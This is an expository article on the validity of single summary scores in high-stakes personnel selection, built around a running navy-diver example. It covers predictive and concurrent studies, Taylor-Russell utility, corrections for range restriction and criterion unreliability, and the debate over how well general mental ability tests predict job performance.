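# Single summary scores in selection for high-stakes roles

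## What does it mean for a selection score to be valid?

Personnel selection is the process of choosing applicants for jobs, training courses or university places. Armies, employers and universities often use a summary score, which is a single number that ranks or screens applicants, based on one test or several measures combined. Psychologists use the term "validity" for how well the evidence supports using such a score for a given purpose. The term has a disputed history, and much of the argument over selection scores depends on what it means.

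Suppose that 1,000 people apply to train as military divers, and the navy has 200 places. Everyone sits the same test, and the navy takes the 200 highest scorers. The test score is the *predictor*. The *criterion* is the later outcome the navy wants to predict, such as completing the course, a supervisor's rating after a year, or accidents. The *selection ratio*, the share of applicants admitted, is 20 percent, and the lowest score admitted is the *cut-off*. The navy also needs to know the *base rate*, the share of applicants who would succeed if it took them all. Test scores alone can't show this, so assume for now that it is half.

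### From a score to a prediction

Test scores and later performance can be plotted on a chart with one dot per person, scores along the bottom and performance up the side. If the score carries information about performance, the dots tend to rise from left to right. The *correlation*, written r, measures how tightly the dots follow a straight line. It is 0 when score and performance have no linear relation and 1 when every dot sits on a rising line. The *regression line* is the line that fits the dots best, and it gives the expected performance for any score.

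Scores and performance are measured in different units, so psychologists convert both into *standard deviations*, the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average. On a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 115 is one standard deviation above average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the navy's top 200 begin at about 113. On the regression line, expected performance in these units equals r times the score. At a correlation of .51, an applicant who scores one standard deviation above average is expected to perform about half a standard deviation above the average applicant. At .31, the expected advantage is less than a third of a standard deviation.

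The correlation between predictor and criterion is the test's *criterion validity*. It depends partly on *reliability*, which is how consistent a measure's results are. Researchers estimate reliability by testing people twice or by checking whether the items on one test agree with each other. Carretta and Ree point out in *Pilot Selection Methods* (2000), a review for the US Air Force, that unreliability in either measure limits the correlation between them. For example, if a diver's rating depends mainly on which supervisor fills in the form, no test can predict it well.

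Crude measures of performance similarly lower the correlation between selection scores and performance. Studies of pilot selection most often record only whether a trainee passed or failed. By Carretta and Ree's figures, a correlation of .50 with graded performance drops to .29 when performance is recorded only as pass or fail and the split is 90 to 10.

For these reasons, the correlation observed in a study is seldom the one a selector wants. Sackett and colleagues (2021) describe the goal as *operational validity*, the correlation between the predictor and a criterion free of measurement error, among all applicants. This correlation is not corrected for measurement error in the predictor, because the navy must decide using the scores it has. Estimating operational validity from the observed correlation requires statistical corrections, which are contested.

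### Testing applicants or testing people already in the job

In a *predictive study*, researchers test applicants and collect the criterion later, after those selected have finished training or spent some months in the job. In a *concurrent study*, researchers test people who already do the job and gather their performance records at about the same time.

The concurrent design is quicker, but working divers differ from applicants because they have learned on the job and exclude those who washed out. Differences in experience alone can obscure the relationship between scores and performance. Carretta and Ree describe a group of 171 F-15 pilots in which ability scores correlated only .10 with ratings of situational awareness, the grasp of what is happening around the aircraft. With flying experience held constant, the correlation rose to .17.

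The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, issued jointly by the American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME), notes that predictive studies keep the time gap between test and outcome and other features of the real situation, which matters for admission or hiring. Concurrent evidence is better suited to other tasks, such as checking a new diagnostic test against an established one.

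Both designs are usually limited to performance data on applicants the organization accepted. The navy never learns how its 800 rejected applicants would have dived, so its study covers a narrower range of scores than the applicant pool had. This *range restriction* usually lowers the observed correlation.

The cleanest remedy is to admit everyone for a while, as the US Army's air arm did during the Second World War. Cucina and Bowling (2016), in *John C. Flanagan's Contributions Within and Beyond I-O Psychology*, recount how it sent 1,143 men to pilot training regardless of their selection test scores, although its normal rules would have excluded 42 percent of them. Men with higher scores completed training more often and had fewer aircraft accidents. This is unusually good evidence because it includes people who would normally have been rejected. Repeating the experiment would be expensive,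 since Carretta and Ree cite estimates from the late 1980s of $50,000 to $80,000 for each trainee who failed to finish Air Force pilot training. It would also mean knowingly training people to fly who had poor prospects.

### Valid for what?

If the navy runs a good predictive study and finds a solid correlation, then on an older view that is enough to show the score is valid. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* quotes the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who wrote in 1946 that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates."

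Whether a selection score is valid depends on the job it is used to select for. Psychologists in the wartime air forces found that vocabulary and mathematics tests were useless for choosing pilots but had substantial predictive value for choosing navigators.

Later theorists denied that a correlation could establish validity even for a named job. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that validity is "not a property of the test" but of what the scores mean and of the actions people base on them. A simple correlation with what he called "a purported criterion" is not enough, because someone still has to ask whether the criterion was worth predicting and what follows from acting on the score.

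Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) turned this into a working method, which is to write out the whole argument from test answers to decision and then examine each step. For the divers, the argument might have four steps: (1) the answers reflect reasoning ability and not practice with the question format; (2) another version of the test would rank people in much the same order; (3) higher scorers dive better; and (4) filling the course by rank does more good than the alternatives. A correlation mainly tests the third step. Kane adds that support for an interpretation does not by itself support a use based on it, and that bad consequences can make a use unacceptable even when the interpretation is well supported.

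The 2014 *Standards* adopt much of this position. Their validity chapter defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for a proposed use, and rejects the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect. In employment, a strong relation between predictor and criterion is "ordinarily not sufficient" to justify using a test. The employer should also consider whether the criterion is meaningful, whether the test suits the full range of applicants, and whether the evidence holds across groups.

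An example in the chapter shows that an accurate prediction may not support a decision. A school district tests children for kindergarten readiness and keeps out the low scorers. The scores may well predict who will do better in kindergarten. But the district needs different evidence to claim that its policy gives children the greatest benefit, because the low scorers might gain the most from attending.

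Textbooks have traditionally divided validity into content, construct and criterion validity. Carretta and Ree describe *content validity* as expert judgment that the items represent a defined area of knowledge or skill, and *construct validity* as the scientific attempt to establish what a test measures. They consider both desirable but neither essential for criterion validity, which requires only that the test predict. The *Standards* treat content, construct and criterion findings as kinds of evidence for one overall judgment.

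Both positions allow that a test can predict performance even when no one knows what it measures. But a selector who does not know why a test predicts performance has little reason to expect it to keep doing so once the job changes or applicants start taking coaching courses, which is a serious problem when the job is dangerous.

Some theorists would still prefer to separate what a score means from whether anyone should act on it. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the joint definition as a single idea. In selection, the disagreement affects vocabulary more than practice, because the navy needs answers to both questions before it turns 800 people away. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) follows the joint definition in its guidelines for employers, the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), which it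 revised to be consistent with the *Standards*.

### What a correlation buys

Grant that the navy has a trustworthy correlation. How many good divers does it gain? H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell of the Western Electric Company worked out the standard answer in 1939. Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, wanted to know what share of the people chosen would succeed, given the base rate, the selection ratio and the correlation. In symbols:

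P(success | selected) = P(score above cut-off *and* performance above standard) ÷ P(score above cut-off)

The method assumes that score and performance together follow a two-dimensional bell curve, whose shape depends on r. The numerator is the portion of the curve above both lines. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* equates the result with the "positive predictive value" that doctors use to answer the same question about a diagnostic test.

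For the navy, the denominator is .20 and the base rate is .50. The correlations .22, .31 and .51 are competing estimates of how well one test of general mental ability, which is what different cognitive tests have in common, predicts job performance. The table lists them between a worthless test and a perfect one.

| Validity (r) | Share of those chosen who succeed | Successes among 200 | Average performance of those chosen, in standard deviations above all applicants | r squared |
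|---|---|---|---|---|
| .00 | 50% | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| .22 | 62% | about 125 | 0.31 | 5% |
| .31 | 67% | about 135 | 0.43 | 10% |
| .51 | 79% | about 158 | 0.71 | 26% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 200 | 1.40 | 100% |

The last column shows why many people underrate selection tests. The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in performance that goes with the score, and "10 percent of the variance" sounds close to nothing. Variance is in squared units, but the gain from selection is in ordinary units of performance and is proportional to r itself. The navy's top 200 scorers average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean on the test, so by the regression line their performance averages r times 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. A test with a validity of .31 therefore gives 31 percent of the improvement in average performance that a perfect test would give.

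Taylor and Russell were criticizing an even harsher index that was popular at the time, 1 − √(1 − r²), by which a correlation of .50 is only 13 percent of perfect. They thought it had made people too pessimistic about ordinary tests. Researchers still disagree about which measure to use. Oh and Le (2024) defend the plain correlation in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*.

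The same correlation can make a test very useful or useless, depending on the share of applicants hired and the base rate, which is the share who could do the job. An employer who must accept every applicant gains nothing from any test. In Taylor and Russell's tables, with a base rate of one half, a test with a validity of .50 does slightly better for an employer who takes the top 20 percent than a perfect test does for one who has to take 65 percent. The base rate can matter just as much. Where only one applicant in twenty could do the job, taking the top fifth on a test with a validity of .50 raises the success rate from 5 to 15 percent, so 85 percent of those selected still fail.

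These figures depend on the method's assumptions. Taylor and Russell took their base rate from a firm's present employees and assumed that applicants resemble them, which is doubtful wherever an earlier screen selected those employees. The method also classifies people only as successes or failures, so a diver who barely misses the standard counts the same as one who gets a partner killed.

The averages also hide many mistakes about individuals. At a correlation of .51, the most favorable of the three estimates, about 42 of the navy's 200 recruits fail, and about 342 of the 800 people it rejected would have succeeded. Even a perfect test would have rejected 300 capable people, because there were only 200 places. The index that Taylor and Russell disliked, √(1 − r²), is useful here. It is .86 at this correlation, so people with identical scores still differ in performance by 86 percent as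 much as applicants in general do.

An applicant who scores one standard deviation above average on the test has roughly a 28 percent chance of failing, compared with 31 percent for one who just reaches the cut-off. In about one in three randomly chosen pairs of applicants, the lower scorer would be the better diver. A navy that fills courses year after year can reasonably rely on the average result, but it has much weaker grounds for confidence about any one applicant.

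### Three things called "one score"

Selecting on "one score" can mean using a single test, a composite of many measures, or a pass mark on either. The wartime aviation program used all three. According to Cucina and Bowling, recruits first took a single screening test, and about half of the 1.25 million who took it passed. Those who passed then took a battery of 20 tests, some on paper and some on apparatus that measured things like reaction time and finger dexterity. Psychologists reported the battery's results on a nine-point scale called the "stanine".

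A single test score and a composite score can look identical on a personnel form but rest on very different amounts of information. A composite also requires a decision about how much weight to give each part. A plain or weighted sum is *compensatory*, so quick reactions can make up for poor map reading in the score, whether or not they would in flight.

A pass mark also changes the decision by discarding most of the information in the score. In the example of the 1,000 would-be divers and the test with a validity of .51, 79 percent of recruits succeed when the navy takes the top 200 in order. If the navy instead sets the pass mark at the average score and draws its 200 recruits by lot from the 500 or so who pass, a candidate who barely passed has the same chance of a place as the top scorer, and only 67 percent of recruits succeed. The navy would do about as well by ranking candidates on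 a test with a validity of .31. An employer who uses a pass mark can therefore get much less from a test than they would expect from the publisher's validity figure for the full range of scores.

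## How does restriction of range distort validity, and how is it corrected?

Suppose the navy's test correlates .51 with diving performance among all 1,000 applicants. If the navy trains only the 200 highest scorers and compares their scores with their diving a year later, it should expect a correlation of only about .27. The test is the same, but the correlation is lower because recruits differ much less in score than applicants did. If applicants' scores had a standard deviation of 15, the recruits' scores would have one of about 7.

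Selecting on the test does not change the regression line. Recruits who score 125 still outperform recruits who score 115 by the margin the line predicts. The scatter around the line, which comes from stamina, luck and everything else the test does not measure, also stays the same. The correlation falls because selection reduces the spread of scores relative to this scatter.

Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, simulate 5,000 people whose scores and performance correlate .60. Among the top half of scorers, the correlation drops to .398.

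This can mislead an employer about which test to keep. In another of their examples, two tests correlate .50 and .45 with performance, and the employer hires on the better one. If it hires the top 30 percent, the correlations among those hired are .29 for the better test and .33 for the unused one. If it hires only the top 5 percent, they are .21 and .30. An employer who trusted these figures would drop the better test, whose correlation fell more because it was used for hiring.

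### Correcting for direct restriction

*Direct restriction* means that the organization selected people on the test itself, from the top down. The statistician Karl Pearson published the standard correction in 1903. It relies on the slope of the regression line and the scatter around it, which such selection does not change.

Let r be the correlation among the people selected and R the correlation among all applicants. Let s be a standard deviation among those selected and S the same quantity among applicants, with x for the test and y for performance. Then:

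Equal slopes: R × S_y / S_x = r × s_y / s_x

Equal scatter: S_y² (1 − R²) = s_y² (1 − r²)

Nobody knows S_y, because the rejected applicants never did the job. But two equations are enough to eliminate it, which leaves:

**R = U r / √(1 + r² (U² − 1))**

Here U is S_x / s_x, where S_x is the standard deviation of test scores among applicants and s_x is the standard deviation among the people studied. With no restriction, U is 1 and the formula returns r unchanged.

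Sackett and colleagues calculate that selecting the top half of applicants directly on a test leaves 60 percent of the original standard deviation, so U is 1.67. With an observed correlation of .25, the numerator is 1.67 × .25, or .418, and the denominator is 1.054, so the corrected correlation is about .40. If U were 1.10, the numerator would be .275, the denominator 1.007, and the corrected correlation about .27.

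Both calculations use the same recruits, scores and performance records, so the assumed U alone determines whether the estimated validity is .40 or .27. At .40, the test delivers 40 percent of the improvement that a perfect test would bring, and at .27, only 27 percent.

The correction also magnifies chance error. If the .25 came from 100 recruits, its 95 percent confidence interval is about .06 to .43. Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, recommend correcting each end of the interval separately, which at a U of 1.67 gives about .09 to .62. By Dunbar and Linn's figures, when the corrected correlation is .50, a study of 100 people needs about 117 more people at a U of 2, or 328 more at a U of 3, to make the corrected value as precise as the uncorrected one was.

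### Whose spread of scores?

An organization can measure the spread of scores among its own recruits, but the spread among applicants is harder to find, and concurrent studies don't measure it at all. Researchers therefore borrow a figure from another source or infer one.

One shortcut is to estimate U from the share of applicants hired. Sackett and colleagues tested this on scores from the SAT, the US college admission test, at 174 colleges and universities. On average, the colleges made offers to 62 percent of applicants, which would give a U of 1.54 if they had chosen on SAT scores alone. The actual average was 1.2, as one would expect if admissions officers also weigh other things. An observed correlation of .25 is corrected to .37 with the inferred U and to .30 with the actual one.

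Another shortcut is to use a test's published norms. Carretta and Ree give the invented example of a law school that uses national norms to correct the validity of its admission test. The corrected figure is probably too high, because applicants to one law school differ less from each other than people in the national group do. Carretta and Ree recommend using the group the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about, which here is the school's applicants.

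Damos argued in 1996 that the uncorrected correlation is usually the best estimate in pilot selection, because airlines never test an unselected public. Carretta and Ree agree that the public is the wrong comparison, but reply that the people who are tested still vary more than the people hired.

A corrected correlation can depend heavily on which group is treated as unrestricted. Dunbar and Linn corrected results from nine Marine Corps clerical courses, using a nationally representative sample of young Americans from 1980 as the unrestricted group. The correlation rose from .20 to .65 among 227 finance clerks and from .11 to .59 among 66 supply trainees. When they approximated removing the lowest fifth of the national sample, the corrected correlations fell to .57 and .51. They wanted one reference group so that the military services could compare results, which is a sensible aim. But many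 of the nation's youth could not enlist, so the .65 does not describe the correlation among people who apply to be finance clerks.

Sackett and colleagues advise against correcting without a trustworthy U, because they think a slight underestimate does less harm than a large overestimate. In a later reply, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, they stress that they support correction when researchers have the information it requires. Researchers still disagree about which U to use for the many past studies that did not report one.

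### Indirect restriction

Organizations often select people on something other than the test being studied. Suppose the navy hired its divers by interview and gave them a reasoning test a year later. Interview performance is partly correlated with reasoning, so the divers still vary less in reasoning than the applicants did. This is called *indirect restriction*. Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, consider it the usual situation in employment and education research outside the military.

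Indirect selection narrows the range of test scores much less than direct selection does. In Sackett and colleagues' calculations, hiring the top 30 percent directly on a test reduces its standard deviation to 52 percent of the original, while hiring the top 30 percent on an interview that correlates .50 with the test reduces it only to 90 percent. A researcher who assumes direct selection in the second case will use far too large a U.

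The opposite error is to put a correctly measured U into the direct formula, which then usually corrects too little. Dunbar and Linn simulated selection of the top half on a third measure that correlated .90 with the test. The test's correlation with performance fell from .60 to .414, and the direct formula raised it only to .540.

If the organization kept scores on the measure it used, a three-variable formula does better. Call that measure z, with U_z for its U ratio:

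R_xy = [r_xy + r_xz r_yz (U_z² − 1)] / √{[1 + r_xz² (U_z² − 1)] [1 + r_yz² (U_z² − 1)]}

This brought the simulated correlation back to .590. But selection often rests on an overall judgment that nobody recorded as a number, which leaves U_z unknown.

Hunter and colleagues devised their procedure for that situation. Every test score combines a *true score*, the average a person would get over many sittings, with measurement error. An interviewer may favor people with high true scores, but cannot favor people who will have a lucky day on a test they have not yet taken. Indirect selection therefore narrows the true scores and leaves the errors as large as before, and those errors hide part of the narrowing. The procedure recovers the U ratio for true scores, U_T, from the observed U and the test's reliability among applicants, r_xx:

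(1/U_T)² = [(1/U)² − (1 − r_xx)] / r_xx

The reanalysis of the US Employment Service studies used an r_xx of .81 and an average U of 1.49, a figure that others dispute. These values give a U_T of 1.77. The researcher then removes measurement error from the observed correlation, applies the formula for direct restriction with U_T, and puts the test's measurement error back in to get the operational validity.

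The procedure assumes that whatever the organization selected on affects performance only through the trait that the test measures. The navy's interviewers would break this assumption if they favored strong swimmers, because swimming helps a diver regardless of his reasoning ability. Hunter and colleagues expect the procedure to correct too little when the assumption fails, but still to be more accurate than the direct formula. *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (Le and Schmidt, 2006) used computer simulations and also found the procedure more accurate than the conventional practice. Carretta and Ree are more doubtful, and report that work on the procedure has largely stopped because the assumption may be impossible to meet.

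In 1972, Bryant and Gokhale published a different formula that drops the assumption but requires the standard deviations of both variables among applicants. Dahlke and Wiernik (2019) improved its later version in *Not Restricted to Selection Research* and provide software for it. The formula suits a study of two tests that all applicants could take, but it suits job performance less well because rejected applicants have no job performance to measure.

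### Selection on several measures

Armed forces often select on a battery of tests and keep all the scores. In 1943 D. N. Lawley extended Pearson's work to this case, and the result is the *Pearson-Lawley* or multivariate correction. It uses covariances, which are correlations before anyone divides out the standard deviations. In matrix notation:

C = V V*⁻¹ C*

V contains the variances and covariances of the selection tests among applicants, and V* contains the same quantities among those selected. C* contains the covariances of those tests with performance among those selected, and C is the estimate for all applicants. The product V*⁻¹C* is the set of regression weights for predicting performance from the tests. As in the direct formula, selection does not change these weights, so the researcher can apply them to the applicants' wider spread of scores. A companion equation makes the correction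 for experimental tests that were not used in selection.

| Correction | Basis of selection | Data needed besides the observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test itself | Standard deviation of the test among applicants and among those selected |
| Three-variable | One other recorded measure | Standard deviation of that measure in both groups, and its correlations with test and performance among those selected |
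| Hunter-Schmidt-Le | Unrecorded judgments | Standard deviation of the test in both groups, and its reliability |
| Bryant-Gokhale | Unrecorded judgments | Standard deviations of both variables in both groups |
| Pearson-Lawley | Several recorded measures | Variances and correlations of all selection measures in both groups, and their correlations with performance among those selected |

Selection can also make a useful test seem to predict failure. After the wartime experiment with unselected pilot trainees, psychologists worked out what they would have seen if only qualified men had trained. Carretta and Ree recount that one test correlated positively with success in the whole group but negatively among the qualified men.

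An applicant who does badly on one test of a battery gets in only by doing well on the others. Low scorers on that test who are admitted are therefore unusually strong in other ways, and they may outperform the rest of those admitted. Suppose the test correlates −.05 with performance among those selected, and the composite used for selection correlates .30 with both the test and performance. If U_z is 2, the three-variable formula gives a corrected correlation of +.17 between the test and performance among all applicants.

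Ree, Carretta and two colleagues showed in 1994 that the three-variable and multivariate corrections can reverse the sign of a correlation. The direct formula cannot, because it multiplies r by a positive number. In one of Carretta and Ree's scenarios, a psychologist sees a negative correlation turn positive, decides that something has gone wrong and switches to the direct formula, which gives him a correlation further from the true value than the uncorrected one.

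### Correcting for an unreliable criterion

Errors in measuring performance also lower the correlation. A separate correction divides r by the square root of the reliability of the performance measure. Hunter and colleagues cite a review in which supervisors' ratings had an average reliability of .47, measured by how well two raters agreed. At that reliability, an observed correlation of .25 becomes .25 / √.47, or .36, before any correction for range restriction.

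The order of the corrections for unreliability and range restriction depends on which group the reliability estimate comes from. Estimates for ratings come from people who already hold the job, so the correction for unreliability goes first. An estimate for the whole applicant pool would be slightly higher, because applicants vary more, and using it would reverse the order. In Hunter and colleagues' example, a reliability of .47 among workers corresponds to .50 among applicants. Both orders give the same result if each uses the reliability for the right group.

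The table applies these corrections to an observed correlation of .25, for a test with a reliability of .80 among applicants.

| U | Direct formula | Hunter-Schmidt-Le | Direct, with criterion reliability of .47 | Hunter-Schmidt-Le, with criterion reliability of .47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | .25 | .25 | .36 | .36 |
| 1.10 | .27 | .29 | .40 | .41 |
| 1.20 | .30 | .33 | .43 | .47 |
| 1.67 | .40 | .60 | .55 | .74 |

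When U is small, the choice of formula hardly matters and most of the increase comes from the criterion. The choice matters a great deal when U is 1.67, but indirect selection could hardly produce a U that large. Sackett and colleagues calculate that even if an employer selected one applicant in a hundred, using a measure that correlates .90 with this test, U would reach only about 1.56.

Dividing by the square root of reliability corrects only for random error. Hunter and colleagues define performance for this purpose as the true score behind supervisors' ratings. If supervisors all favor confident talkers, the corrected figure estimates how well the test would predict a perfectly consistent version of that preference. The correction also treats every disagreement between two supervisors as error, even when each saw a different part of the job.

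### Extrapolating below the cut-off

All corrections for range restriction assume that the relation between the selection measure and the other variables follows a straight line (*linearity*) and that the scatter around the line is equally wide at every score (*homoscedasticity*). They do not require bell-shaped distributions. Carretta and Ree argue that the ordinary correlation already relies on both assumptions, so anyone willing to calculate a correlation can also correct it.

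Correcting the correlation requires a stronger assumption than calculating it. For a correlation to summarize the navy's 200 recruits, the relationship between score and diving performance has to be roughly linear above the cut-off of 113. For the correction to work, the relationship has to stay linear down through scores at which the navy admitted nobody. It may stay linear, it may flatten so that applicants who score 95 dive about as well as those who score 110, or performance may collapse below 95 because people cannot follow the decompression tables. The records of the 200 recruits could look the same in all three cases, and so would the corrected correlation. Dunbar and Linn recommend plotting the data to look for curves and uneven scatter, but a plot can reveal these only in the range of scores for which there are data.

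According to their review of simulations, the correction is likely to be too low if the regression line is flatter at extreme scores than in the middle, and too high if the line is steeper there or the scatter narrows. These errors grow as selection becomes harsher. In one set of simulations with a flattened line, the three-variable formula was almost exact when the top half was selected. When only the top tenth was selected, the same flattening made the result too low by about .12, on a scale slightly wider than that of the correlation itself.

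On average, corrected validities are still more accurate than uncorrected ones. Carretta and Ree cite a study by Held and Foley, which used Navy enlistment test scores from 147,288 people and narrowed the group in stages to its top tenth. Every corrected validity was closer to the full-group value than the uncorrected one, though the corrections were less accurate at the most severe cuts. An earlier review of more than 700 validity studies concluded that corrected figures were generally still too low. Overcorrection was common, however, in an experiment at seven Navy technical schools, where the criterion was the number of days a student took to finish. The full group in that experiment consisted of students who had completed their courses and whom the Navy had already screened, so its artificial cut-offs could not show what happens below the real one.

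A correlation also averages over the whole range of scores, while a decision about a cut-off concerns one part of it. If the navy is considering lowering its cut-off from 113 to 105, it needs to know how well people who score between 105 and 113 would dive. The performance of recruits just above 113 gives some indication. The navy has no evidence of its own about applicants who score 90, and using the corrected correlation to predict their performance means assuming that the relationship seen among recruits also holds at lower scores.

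*The Classification Program* (DuBois, 1947) includes the psychologist Robert Thorndike's account of why the wartime air forces ran the experiment with unselected trainees. The psychologists already had formulas to correct for selection, but they wanted to check the formulas' assumptions, and some of the statistical problems of correcting for several successive screenings seemed unsolved. Thorndike added that results for actual men would persuade laymen far better than calculations of what might have happened. The air forces later raised their standards until they were disqualifying about 70 percent of the new trainees who took the classification tests.

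## How well does one test of general ability predict job performance?

In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarized research on 19 ways of selecting staff and put the operational validity of a general mental ability test at .51. Most personnel psychologists accepted that figure for more than twenty years. Sackett and colleagues lowered it to .31 in a paper published online in 2021 and in print in 2022. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) used newer data and estimated it at .22. These are the three estimates used earlier for the navy's test.

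Each figure is an average from meta-analysis, which pools the results of many separate studies.

| Estimate | Data | Average observed correlation | After correction for unreliable ratings | Correction for range restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .51 | US Employment Service studies of jobs of medium complexity | .28 | .36 | U of 1.5 for every study |
| .31 | 884 studies of 88,894 people in jobs of all levels | .24 | .31 | None |
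| .22 | 153 samples of 40,740 people, all from this century | .16 | about .21 | Predictive studies only |

Most of the fall from .51 to .31 comes from dropping a correction. The further fall to .22 comes from lower observed correlations.

### The studies behind .51

The US Employment Service ran more than 700 validity studies of its General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) over several decades. State unemployment offices used the battery to give career guidance and refer jobless people to employers. In about 80 percent of the studies, staff tested people who already held the job. In the rest, they tested applicants but kept the scores from the employer. Supervisors then rated each worker's performance, usually on a standard form.

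In 1983 Hunter analyzed the first 515 studies and sorted the jobs into five levels of complexity. The .51 is his result for the middle level, where the average observed correlation was .28. Correcting for an assumed rating reliability of .60 raised the correlation to .36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to .51.

That last step needed the spread of scores among applicants for each job, which nobody had recorded. Hunter pooled the workers from all the jobs and used their spread instead. The standard deviation within a typical job was 67 percent of the pooled one, which gives the U of 1.5.

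Sackett and colleagues think that figure is far too high for studies in which the employer never saw the scores. They offer three propositions about concurrent studies:

1. The employer almost never hired the workers on the test under study, so any range restriction is indirect.
2. Whatever the employer did hire on seldom correlates highly with that test.
3. Indirect restriction therefore narrows the spread of test scores only slightly.

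For the second proposition, they searched for correlations between ability tests and other selection methods and found none much above .50. Structured interviews correlated about .30 with ability. The third proposition rests on the calculations described earlier, in which hiring on an interview that correlates .50 with a test narrows the spread of test scores by only about a tenth. They also point to the 264 later GATB studies, which followed the same procedures and had a U of only 1.06.

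The same problem affects other meta-analyses. Jesús Salgado and his co-authors gathered 120 European studies of ability tests and had values of U for 20 of them, averaging 1.61. They applied that average to all 120 studies, although 78 percent had tested current employees, and their estimate rose from .29 to .62. More than half of the 20 studies had inferred U from hiring rates, which exaggerates restriction.

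Sackett and colleagues dropped the range restriction correction and averaged four bodies of data, weighted by the number of people in each: the older GATB studies (.32), the later ones (.27), Salgado's European collection (.40) and a smaller British one (.28). The average was .31. About 86 percent of the people were in GATB studies, so the new estimate is largely a reanalysis of the same evidence. Dropping the correction accounts for about .15 of the .20 difference from the old estimate.

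They also checked how far off their estimate of .31 might be. Assuming the heaviest average range restriction they consider plausible would raise it only to .34. If they also assumed that the ratings were less reliable, it would reach .36.

### Was the range restricted or not?

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute Sackett and colleagues' assumptions and method. They argue that the basis for hiring could plausibly correlate as highly as .90 with the test, that employers often hire 30 percent of applicants or fewer, and that the correction formula understates the effect of range restriction.

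If an employer already tests ability, the score it hires on can easily correlate highly with the test. For example, if a firm hires on the plain sum of an ability test and an unrelated measure with the same spread, the sum correlates .71 with the test. If the two measures correlate .30 with each other, the sum's correlation with the test rises to .81. If the firm then gave its staff a new ability test that ranked people much as the old one did, the range of their scores would be substantially restricted.

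Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, asks why anyone should assume such firms were rare. He quotes a 2010 article that Sackett co-authored, which called cognitive ability "the workhorse of employee selection." He adds that even employers who don't use a test select for reasoning through school qualifications and interviews, and that people tend to move into jobs that match their ability.

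In its reply, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett's side accepts that range restriction can be severe in the settings Oh and colleagues describe, but considers those settings uncommon. Most of the original studies also do not report how the employer chose its workers, so a meta-analyst lacks the data to calculate a correction.

Other defenders of the old figure say that Hunter did not have to guess how much the spread of scores had narrowed, because the GATB manual gives the standard deviation for each sample. Scores plainly varied less among workers in one job than among workers in general. They argue that this narrower spread lowered the correlations and needs to be corrected for, whatever its cause.

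Whether they are right depends on when the range of ability narrowed. If people who seek clerical work already resemble each other in ability, the whole workforce is too broad a comparison for a firm hiring clerks, just as national norms were for the law school. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes (2023) defend the workforce as the right comparison for the GATB's original purpose, because a counselor advising unemployed people might see anyone. They concede that validity may be lower when an employer chooses among its own applicants and measures job performance by supervisors' ratings.

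In 1994, Sackett and Daniel Ostgaard found that the standard deviation of test scores among applicants for a particular job was on average only 10 percent smaller than in the workforce as a whole. Applied to Hunter's data, that adjustment lowers U from 1.5 to 1.35 and the estimate from .51 to about .46. For the older GATB studies of jobs at all levels, it gives about .42.

Even a U of 1.35 is hard to explain by hiring alone. Sackett and colleagues calculated that, with a test about as reliable as the GATB, employers would have to hire only one applicant in ten, on a basis that correlated about .80 with the test. Their calculations leave out dismissals and promotions after hiring, which could narrow the range further. The critics disagree about the cause. Kulikowski stresses that people sort themselves into jobs by ability, but Cucina and Hayes think this unlikely because people judge their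 own ability poorly. They reviewed the GATB jobs, found that only 4 percent of the studies involved work requiring a degree, and concluded that nobody has a solid explanation for the narrow spread.

Cucina and Hayes cite a large review of clerical jobs in which observed correlations averaged .23 in predictive studies, which test applicants, and .21 in concurrent studies, which test current employees. If predictive studies had much more range restriction, their correlations should be lower, other things being equal. The similar correlations suggest similar restriction in both designs, but they do not show whether it was heavy or light. Applicants and employees also differ in experience and in how hard they try on the test, which could affect the comparison.

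Fine (2025) avoided part of this difficulty by using applicant groups without range restriction. He gave existing members and applicants the same assessment and used the same measure of performance for both, in samples of 2,942 and 2,880 people from two large financial institutions. The validities for members and applicants did not differ significantly, and correcting the concurrent results for range restriction would probably have made them too high. This supports Sackett's position on study design. It is weaker evidence about ability tests, because Fine describes the samples as "consumer" samples and the tool only as an assessment.

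Both sides accept the observed correlations and the high proportion of studies that tested current employees. How employers originally chose those workers is also a question of fact, but few records exist, so both sides rely on what they think employers usually did. How to handle the missing records is a matter of judgment. Sackett and colleagues prefer to err on the low side, while their critics argue that a deliberately conservative estimate is biased.

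An estimate of .51 is difficult to defend for a firm choosing among its own applicants, since even the critics' preferred adjustment lowers it. When supervisors' ratings are the measure of job performance, the older data fit an average from about .31 to a little over .40. The two sides still disagree. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, defend the continued use of ability tests in hiring and admissions. Their co-authors include Oh, Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran, three other prominent researchers on selection.

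### Lower correlations in newer studies

The argument about Hunter's correction cannot explain the drop to .22, because the observed correlation in the 153 samples from this century averaged only .16. Even with a U of 1.5 for every study, the estimate would be about .30.

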